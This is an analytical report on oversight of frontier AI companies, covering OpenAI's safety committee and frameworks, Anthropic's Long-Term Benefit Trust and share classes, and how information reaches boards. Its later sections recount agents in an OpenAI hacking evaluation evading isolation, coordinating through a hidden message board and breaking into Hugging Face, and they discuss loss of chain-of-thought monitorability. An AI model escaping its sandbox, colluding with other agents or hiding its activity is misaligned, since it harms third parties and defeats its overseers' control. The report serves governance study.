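The usual response to harm inside the company is to add gates earlier in development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already includes one. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI should halt its development until the company has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

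OpenAI added more checks that can halt work on a model in August 2026. When it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also suspended training for two weeks. Its new controls increase the computing power needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff cannot dismiss a suspected breach as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they must pause the activity, TechSpot reports. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

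These measures show that a company can stop work well before release, even at considerable cost. They also show that OpenAI was unprepared. Not For Private Gain complains that the company improvised its safeguards for Astra because it had not yet written the Critical-level standards its framework called for. The framework is also voluntary. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking its other framework, but that one mostly covers externally deployed models.

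It is also unclear whether the SSC could impose an early stop itself. The California memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development and lets it require "mitigation measures", but the most drastic measure the memorandum mentions is halting a release. OpenAI could argue that the committee therefore has no power to stop a training run. The committee could reply that pausing training is also a mitigation measure, and a milder one than halting a release.

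Even with clear authority, four part-time directors could not decide within 30 minutes whether to interrupt a training run, so staff or automated systems have to make that decision. The committee could approve the rules in advance, receive a report each time someone stops a run, and decide when work may resume after a serious incident. It would be best suited to deciding when to resume, because the work has already stopped and members have time to ask questions. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose what the SSC did, if anything, in response to the incidents of 2026.

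## The power to appoint and remove directors

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can decide who fills most of the seats on the company's board. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), so unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they can't hold back a model's release.

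### From the trustees to a model

The trustees advise Anthropic's board and leaders on critical decisions, particularly about the risks and social effects of AI, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke became a trustee in 2026. If they think Anthropic tests its models too hastily, for example, they can start by telling the company. If its leaders disagree, the trustees can turn to the directors they elected, and they can replace those directors if they disagree too.

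The new directors would still have to win a board vote to order more testing or appoint a new CEO. They also wouldn't take orders from the trustees, and may in good faith balance profit and public purpose differently than the trustees would.

New directors also inherit the company's financial commitments. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after 30 September 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Anthropic kept about $117 billion from selling shares that November, so it could probably afford a short pause in releases, but a long slowdown would be harder to afford under any board.

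The LTBT's power to elect directors has grown over several years. At first it could elect one of five directors, with a second and third seat to follow, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the timing depended on dates and on how much money the company raised. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the CEO of the drug company Novartis, joined.

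The majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four seats, resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous guide to the company's charter. That left three directors in trust seats and three whom shareholders had elected. Under the charter at the time, the CEO, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. (A vote on his own dismissal would presumably have counted as one.)

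For more than four months, the trust had the right to a board majority but did not have one. Its legal power was intact, since the trustees could have named a replacement, and they may have had good reasons to search carefully. But a body that acts only through directors has less power while it leaves a seat empty.

### Seven seats and five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The company has five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

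| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all Class A shares | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
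| T | The LTBT | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The LTBT elects four of the seven directors through its single Class T share, which has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. The founders would therefore win all three seats even if every Class A share were voted against their candidates. Selling more Class A stock to the public would not change that result.

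The founders need a special share because they own little of the company. Dario Amodei had only about 2% before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg estimates that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion for all seven. He also says that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. These figures imply that there are roughly 17 billion shares in total and that the founders own about a tenth of them.

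The founders' control also depends on agreement among themselves. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders deadlock over a candidate who has 60% of the Class A votes, that candidate also gets 60% of the Class F votes, so the Class A holders decide the election.

The trust's directors hold four of the board's seven seats, so when all seven directors vote, the trust's directors can carry a decision alone only if all four agree. If one sides with the three directors the founders elected, the trust's side loses. The trustees could replace that director, but probably not before the vote.

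Zinner reports that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, but who gives it is unverified. The trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority. If the founders give the approval, they could keep the trust from a working majority by rejecting its candidates for the fourth seat. If someone independent of management gives it, the requirement might do little more than screen out poor choices.

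The Class F share disappears once the number of the seven founders still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days, while the Class T share has no expiry date. Class A holders would then elect the three other directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

The board would also become harder to replace. Once Class F is gone, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trustees should not have to wait for a director's term to end, because they can remove directors as well as elect them.

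### Who chooses the trustees

Trustees serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit, and appoint their own successors by majority vote. The founders and the public have no vote. This prevents the founders from filling the trust with allies, but also means outsiders cannot vote out a bad trustee.

Anthropic has some input. It says the trustees consult it when choosing new trustees, and they must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the CEO's sister, who also chairs the board.

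Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on such a committee. It exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because the LTBT elects most of the board. The trust's power therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that hears about new trustees in advance. The right to notice doesn't let her block an appointment, but it would give her time to argue against it.

Four of the trust's five positions were filled in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Bernanke; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that month.

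Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with his work at RAND, a research organization. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, according to a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Mowshowitz considers the current trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees may be better at spotting a weak director than a weak safety test, and would need others to tell them when a test is weak.

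### Notice, consultation and the safety committee

Advance notice matters more to the LTBT than to a committee that can block an action directly. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before taking steps such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, or before most of the company's shares are transferred. The trustees could question their directors and perhaps replace one if they had a month's warning, but with only a day's they could do little more than call the current directors.

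The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework, also required the board to consult the LTBT when approving changes to the policy. The trustees could therefore object before Anthropic loosened a safeguard, but they had no right to veto the change. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and it is unverified whether the current version still requires this consultation.

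Trustees who meet only occasionally need directors who follow safety closely. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. According to loops, the LTBT fills both of their seats, although this is inferred for Liddell from how the other seats were filled. The trustees could therefore replace the whole committee without removing any director the founders elect.

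It is unverified whether this committee can hold back a release or only review the company's work and report to the board. Even a committee that only reviews would shorten the route from a safety problem to a board decision, because its two members could raise the problem themselves without the trustees having to hear about it first.

### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over appointments than the LTBT. It can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's PBC, while the LTBT elects four of Anthropic's seven. OpenAI's founders have no separate share that lets them elect directors.

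Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are also directors of the company, which makes it difficult for the Foundation to hold the company's board to account. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Zico Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board without a seat on the company's board. If the company's directors approved a reckless launch, the Foundation's board would have to hold them to account by removing most of its own members from the company's board. Anthropic's trustees and directors are different people, so the trustees can judge a decision they did not make.

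The advantage of sharing directors is that the Foundation's board knows what the company's board knows, since most of its members sit on both. The LTBT's trustees depend on notices, advice sessions and whatever the directors they appointed choose to pass on. OpenAI's arrangement therefore reduces the information asymmetry between its two boards but also makes them less independent of each other.

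The terms of the restructuring addressed this in a small way by calling for a second nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board by late October 2026. Whether OpenAI named one by then is unverified. Two such directors could confer and record a dissent, but the others could easily outvote them.

The two overseers also have different financial interests. The Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so it grows richer as the company does. The LTBT loses no money from a costly delay, which makes it easier for the trustees to favour caution. This is also the main reason investors might want a way to overrule them.

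### Who can overrule the trust

The public evidence on overrides is incomplete, and some of it describes Anthropic before its listing. Earlier reports said that changing the trust's powers required the support of shareholders with 85% of the voting power, but that figure is unverified for the company today.

The charter that loops examined in October 2026 gave other shareholders no way to override the LTBT. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. This led loops to infer that any procedure for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Anthropic then adopted a new charter for the listing, so the inference may no longer hold.

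Mowshowitz, writing about the listing documents, disagrees, saying that the founders and employees can together overrule the LTBT. This would be consistent with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, which limits employees' Class E votes to "certain limited matters". Changing the trust could well be one of them. The exact procedure, including how large a majority of employees it requires, remains unverified.

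The two versions differ greatly. If the 85% threshold applies to the general vote as now divided, the founders' 50.1% would not be enough for an override. They would need another 34.9 percentage points out of the 49.9 that Class A holders have, or about 70% of all Class A votes. Public investors could not get past 49.9% without the founders, so the founders could veto any override.

If the founders need only the employees' votes, Anthropic's leaders and their staff could decide the trust's future without outside investors. Because the trust is meant to check those leaders, this would be more worrying than an override by distant shareholders, unless the employees were prepared to vote against their bosses.

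The founders apparently can't outnumber the trust's directors by adding seats to the board, because the registration statement provides that Class T directors will make up a majority of the authorized seats. Anthropic has planned for the Class T share passing to another holder. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if the new holder had no duty to Anthropic's mission. Those provisions would limit the directors only as far as someone was willing and able to enforce them.

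### The case for and against a kill switch

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* predates the trust's board majority. The post's main complaint is that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust under terms Anthropic had not published. The post argues that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Some of this has aged. The trust has since filled a majority of the board, and the main outside investors have less voting power than the post's readers might have feared. Amazon and Google held about 28% of Anthropic's stock after the listing, by Zinner's figures, all of it in Class N, which has no general vote. (Zinner notes that suppliers who own stock also have contractual rights over financing and payments, though he reports no sign that any of them has used those rights to put pressure on Anthropic.)

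The complaint about the override is still a good one, because an override can constrain the trustees even if no one uses it. Trustees who want to replace two directors and slow the company down may settle for speaking privately to the CEO if they expect the founders and employees to abolish the trust in response. Outsiders would see that the trust had never been overruled and might take this as proof of its independence.

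Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries about the opposite problem, an overseer whom nobody can remove. He favours giving investors a "kill switch", citing the history of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several US states then withdrew almost $1 billion in pension money from Unilever, according to Fortune (2026).

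Fried told Fortune that on the ice cream maker's board, "basically these people could do whatever they wanted." He had assumed nobody would copy the arrangement until OpenAI put a nonprofit board in charge of a business. That board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but the dismissal failed when nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

Several considerations support a kill switch for the LTBT. Its trustees pick their own successors, have no term limit and lose no money if they make a serious mistake. They could also misjudge safety, for instance by replacing a careful CEO with a reckless one. Without an override, only a court or the trustees themselves could correct such mistakes. Investors may also be more willing to fund a company if they know the trustees can be overridden.

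But Ben & Jerry's is an imperfect guide to AI. Unilever's shareholders bore much of the financial cost of the board's decision, so they had an obvious claim to a say in it. When an AI company releases a dangerous model, many of the people at risk own no shares, so they can't vote. Overseers who protect them will sometimes cost investors a great deal of money. If investors can respond by removing the overseers, the protection will fail in the expensive cases, which matter most.

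The usual compromise is a high threshold. At 85%, investors could remove trustees who had alarmed nearly everyone, but a bare majority unhappy about a delayed product could not. A high threshold helps less if a few insiders hold most of the votes. Fried wants investors to have the switch, but at Anthropic outside investors couldn't use one on their own if it depended on the general vote.

If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees hold the power to abolish the trust. That would give them some protection if the trust went badly wrong, but ordinary shareholders would have to hope that the founders agreed with them. The trust would rely mainly on employees for protection against the founders. Many employees may care enough about safety to refuse to abolish the trust, but they also own stock, and a delay that the trustees pushed for could lower its price.

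## What a body is allowed to review

Anthropic's trustees choose directors, and directors can vote on anything the company does. Most oversight bodies have narrower powers, which apply only to a list of matters called the remit. A committee that can halt an unsafe release may have no say over a military contract, a subsidiary's product or a model that only employees use.

### How companies draw a remit

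The most obvious limit is the subject a body can review, such as users' posts for Meta's Oversight Board. Other subject limits are harder to spot. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that staff can measure it and that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would be hard to fit within these criteria because it builds up slowly. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, a model's ability to influence people's views, from the framework because it did not fit the criteria. This kind of exclusion, called a carve-out, left persuasion to other company policies.

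A company can also divide oversight among its legal entities. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee the most serious risks for the purposes of European law, while an American subsidiary is responsible for complying with California law. Other remits depend on the customer. A body that could review only consumer products would have no right to examine a version of the same model sold to an army with fewer safeguards. A remit may also cover only some stages of a model's life, such as its release but not its training or internal deployment.

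Whoever decides whether doubtful cases fall within a body's remit can narrow that remit without changing its wording. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, the panel of company leaders that reviews test results, decides these cases. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the group's members and its chair, who has the final say within the group, so management chooses the people who decide what the framework covers.

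### What "safety and security" includes

The remit of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) depends on the phrase "safety and security", which OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) doesn't define and qualifies in different ways. The SSC oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Its approval right covers the company's actions relating to safety and security "as described above", which seems to carry over the same limit. But the rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission applies to safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise". The Delaware Department of Justice adds "and its technology".

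A matter could therefore be a safety or security issue for the directors without needing the SSC's approval. For example, a break-in at the payroll department is a security issue for the enterprise but has little to do with developing or deploying models.

The label also matters because directors may weigh shareholders' financial interests in ordinary business decisions but not in safety issues. Executives therefore have more reason to call a decision business when more money is involved. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never published how it interprets the phrase.

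The SSC's power is clearest for public releases. The memorandum lets it halt the release of "models or AI systems", which probably includes a new product built on an old model, such as an agent that can spend a user's money. What counts as a release is less clear. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to reassess a model if publishing its weights, letting customers retrain it or adding significant features means the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. The memorandum has no such list, so OpenAI could call a major new feature an update and argue that there was no release for the committee to halt.

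Training is part of "model development", so the SSC may oversee it, although its power to stop a training run is doubtful. It is also unclear which runs the committee should be told about. For a model below the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework calls for a review during development only if OpenAI's own forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI then picks a checkpoint, a saved version of the unfinished model, to assess.

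OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 show how much can be decided at this stage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. That account does not mention the SSC. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. There is no public information on whether the committee had a say in either decision.

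A month later, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still writing the rules. If they send this documentation to the SSC, the committee would have something definite to review.

It is harder to tell whether the SSC may review the defence contract OpenAI made with the Pentagon in February 2026, because the published terms do not mention types of customer. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to reveal whether the SSC reviewed the deal. The California Attorney General secured a list of six corporate actions that need the nonprofit's written approval, such as creating new shares that can vote for directors, but signing a customer contract is not among them.

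There is a good argument that the SSC should see such a contract anyway. Running a model for the military is a deployment, and the contract may determine which safeguards stay on and how much OpenAI can learn about the model's use. OpenAI could reply that choosing customers is ordinary business and that the committee oversees only "processes and practices". The most natural reading may be that the SSC can review the safeguards but not the decision many people most want overseen, which is whether OpenAI should work for the Pentagon at all.

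The last decision is whether to make a technical change that makes a model harder to monitor. One of OpenAI's main ways of catching misbehaviour is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A new design might make the model cheaper to run but its reasoning harder to follow. Not For Private Gain cites reports that Astra uses a technique of this kind.

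Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the SSC about the problem in October 2026. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the monitorability of frontier models was degrading and urged OpenAI not to pursue developments that would reduce it further. They called the new designs reported in the press "supposed", so the letter does not confirm those reports. But Korbak had worked on finding the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models, which suggests that the drop was real.

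A design change that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor concerns both safety and model development, so it probably falls within the remit of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. However, engineers may see it as a decision about efficiency, and neither of OpenAI's frameworks makes a loss of monitorability alone a reason for review. The Preparedness Framework includes readable reasoning among the possible safeguards, so losing it could invalidate an earlier safety report. The Frontier Governance Framework treats a model's ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring as a sign of higher risk. Under either framework, OpenAI would probably find the problem only after it had built and tested the model, when going back to the old design could mean months of retraining. To hear about such changes in time, the committee would need a remit that explicitly includes them.

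### What OpenAI's two frameworks cover

Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the newer framework applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to the company's legal duties, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The texts support the criticism about which stages the frameworks cover, but not about which subjects they cover.

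| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
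| Internal deployment | Significant agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability | "In some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |

The newer framework covers more kinds of harm than the Preparedness Framework and sets a much lower threshold for severity. Its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and OpenAI expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release. But the newer framework applies only to models that meet legal definitions, which depend partly on the computing power used in training. The Preparedness Framework has no such cut-off, so it could cover a small model with surprising abilities.

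The critics also somewhat overstate how much the two frameworks differ on outside testing. They say the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to it, while the newer framework only makes it an option. But under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI brings in outside testers only if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testing is available.

The gap over internal deployment is more serious. The Frontier Governance Framework's provision for internal use seems not to cover an employee who uses an unreleased model to help design a pathogen, because the model would not have evaded anyone's oversight. The framework also states that a model with acceptable remaining risks "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but doesn't name who approves it.

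The Preparedness Framework covers more internal use, but its coverage varies by risk. If a model reaches the High threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", a term the company does not define. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, qualifies its summary of this requirement with "probably". At the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, the safeguards against misuse apply to external deployment.

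A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's research as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI would get most of that benefit by using the model internally, but the only specific requirement at this level is security controls. A model that can also act for long periods without direction may need a further report on misalignment.

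OpenAI plans to close some of these gaps. In August it promised to extend the Preparedness Framework's safeguards across training and deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sorts safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. To widen the SSC's work as well as the staff's, OpenAI would also have to specify which decisions at each stage go to the SSC.

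Other companies set different limits on what these bodies can review. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such policies differ but share plans for halting development and for internal and external oversight. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, executives who decided to deploy a model that needed stronger safeguards had to send their decision and the supporting reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they did not need consent from either body.

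Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework dealt with internal use more directly by extending the company's safety case reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Safety cases are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. The remit was wide, but the reviewers were part of the company and therefore not independent. It is unverified whether both companies' current rules assign the same decisions to the same bodies.

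### Narrow and broad remits

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has a narrow remit, which is to advise on what healthy interactions with AI should look like. OpenAI set it up in October 2025 with eight specialists in fields such as psychology and psychiatry. The company said it would remain responsible for its own decisions.

Such a narrow remit has advantages. OpenAI could choose members who know the subject well and who don't have to divide their time between teenagers' mental health and cyberattacks. If a product harms users' mental health, outsiders know which advisers to ask about it. Members with an open-ended remit can more easily say afterwards that they were busy with other issues.

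OpenAI's council of well-being experts can do little if harm comes from a decision its members see as outside their subject, such as a change in how OpenAI measures a product's success. The council can only advise. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could hold back a harmful product, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any rule requiring the council's objections to reach the SSC, so a warning could go no further than the council.

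Broad remits leave fewer gaps of this kind and also cover dangers that nobody foresaw. A list of dangers written in 2023 would probably not have included models leaving each other messages during testing. A company also can't escape a broad remit by renaming a product or moving it to another subsidiary.

When a committee's remit is a broad phrase, someone has to decide which cases it covers. If executives prepare the committee's agenda, they will in practice settle most of the doubtful cases, and the members may never learn that there was any doubt. "Safety and security" could cover all four decisions discussed above, at least in part, but the first is the only one that OpenAI clearly has to bring to the committee. For a part-time body, a short list of decisions that must always come before it may be more useful than a broad phrase.

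A company can combine a list of matters the body may review, which would make the company's duty clear, with a general clause that would let the body take up anything else that seriously affects safety. When it is unclear whether the body may review something, the body should decide, since executives have an interest in the answer. It could abuse that right by meddling in ordinary business, but a company could limit the damage by requiring a majority vote and written reasons.

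### Opening an inquiry without a referral

A general clause is of little use if members must wait for the company to bring them a question. The company can then leave out the most important one, as Meta did when it consulted its Oversight Board about expanding Community Notes. A power of own-initiative review lets members choose a subject and open an inquiry themselves.

The SSC has at least part of this power. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can review decisions and require reports and information from OpenAI's leadership as needed for the board's oversight. The board can then reverse a decision or order a different course. The wording does not require executives to refer a decision first, so the committee could ask why staff resumed a training run even if the run was not on its agenda. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee the investigation of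 the Hugging Face incident, so the company accepts that at least some failures in internal testing fall within the committee's remit.

The power is limited because the reports come from the leadership whose decisions the committee is reviewing, and the framework does not mention a right to question junior staff. OpenAI also wrote the framework before the restructuring, when there was only one board. The power to reverse decisions presumably now belongs to the nonprofit's board, since the SSC is one of its committees, but OpenAI has not updated the text to reflect this.

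Inquiries also have drawbacks. They take up the time of safety staff, who may already have too little, and members may choose topics because they are in the news. Executives who expect an inquiry may put less in writing.

With little effort, the committee could use the power to check how the company sorts its decisions. Each quarter, it could pick a few model changes, contracts and internal deployments that staff had judged to be outside its remit, and ask them to explain why. If most of the judgments looked sensible, members could leave the sorting to staff with more confidence. If members found that a change listed as a routine engineering update affected how well a model could be monitored, they would know that the remit needed rewriting.

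## What executives tell the people who oversee them

A committee checking how a company sorts its decisions has to start from lists written by staff, who can only include the decisions they know about. Much of what matters for safety starts with employees far junior to the people who write reports for directors.

Suppose an engineer notices that a model under test has reached a website it shouldn't be able to reach. She tells her team leader, who tells the security team. A security manager decides whether to include it in a monthly report to an executive. The executive then decides whether to tell the committee that oversees safety, which would probably get only one line about it in a briefing.

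The news can get lost at any of these steps. The engineer may never see what the model did, because nobody reviews most of what models do in tests. She may see it and take it for a harmless glitch. A manager may leave it out to avoid trouble or because the executive likes short reports. It may reach the committee after the test is over, or arrive on time but deep in a document too long for part-time directors to finish.

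All of these produce the same information asymmetry, but they need different remedies. A rule against misleading the board does nothing about an event nobody noticed, and better monitoring doesn't help if an executive withholds the results.

### What OpenAI's directors did not know in 2023

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made the best-known complaint about executives filtering what a board hears. She left OpenAI's board after it dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back in November 2023. On *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, she accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and, in some cases, lying to it. She said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had repeatedly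 given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.

Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), in The Wall Street Journal, describes two cases in which Altman gave the board false or incomplete information. He told the board that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Board member Helen Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one. The directors also learned of Microsoft's unreviewed test of GPT-4 in India from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it.

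In a 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors while he was the company's chief scientist and a director. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the problems disappear. Sutskever also conceded that much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

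Altman told the AI for Good summit in 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly and had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

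These answers mostly address whether the omissions were serious rather than whether they happened. Altman may have been right that ChatGPT was a minor launch by the standards of the time, and almost nobody predicted its success. But if the chief executive decides what is minor, the directors can't correct him when he is wrong. Toner's claim about the safety processes is more important for oversight and the hardest for outsiders to check, since it depends on what people said in private meetings.

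### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is better documented, and most of what went wrong happened well below the chief executive. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, separate copies that each had its own task. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart from one another and, in this test, off the internet. The agents got around both restrictions by misusing an internal service that supplied them with software packages, including by turning it into a message board.

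The following timeline comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published that August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Left their first known file in the package service | No known response |
| 12 May | Posted a first message, asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Used the service to reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
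| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Responders to an alert traced the activity to ExploitGym and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and blocked known routes |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No known response |
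| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | No known response |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a breach; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | | Staff connected their investigation to Hugging Face's |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |

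At least two groups of staff had therefore seen the message board before the break-in at Hugging Face, one in late May and one on 27 June. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that it existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered. They repaired an internal service that they knew agents had taken over, but two days later the agents had a new message board.

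Part of the explanation is how OpenAI classified the problem. The company at first understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. A security team responds to a break-in by finding and fixing the vulnerability. An alignment researcher would also have asked why agents with separate tasks were helping one another get around restrictions, and whether they would try again after the fix. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take several specialist teams.

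The later failure was simpler because nobody noticed the problem. OpenAI had software that scanned models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour but had not turned it on for these evaluations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the monitoring OpenAI had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

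OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to discover its own part in it, and did so partly by luck. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them while responding to its own break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies then found further traces in common and realized they were probably investigating the same event. During that week, even an honest executive could not have given the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an accurate account.

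OpenAI (2026) has since accepted that it escalated early signs of misalignment badly, and that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

### Too much to read

Even attentive staff might have missed a lot. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to Altman in August and quoted a Reuters report on how OpenAI tests its models. Four people familiar with the work had told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

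The outside investigators had the same difficulty. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI supplied roughly 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

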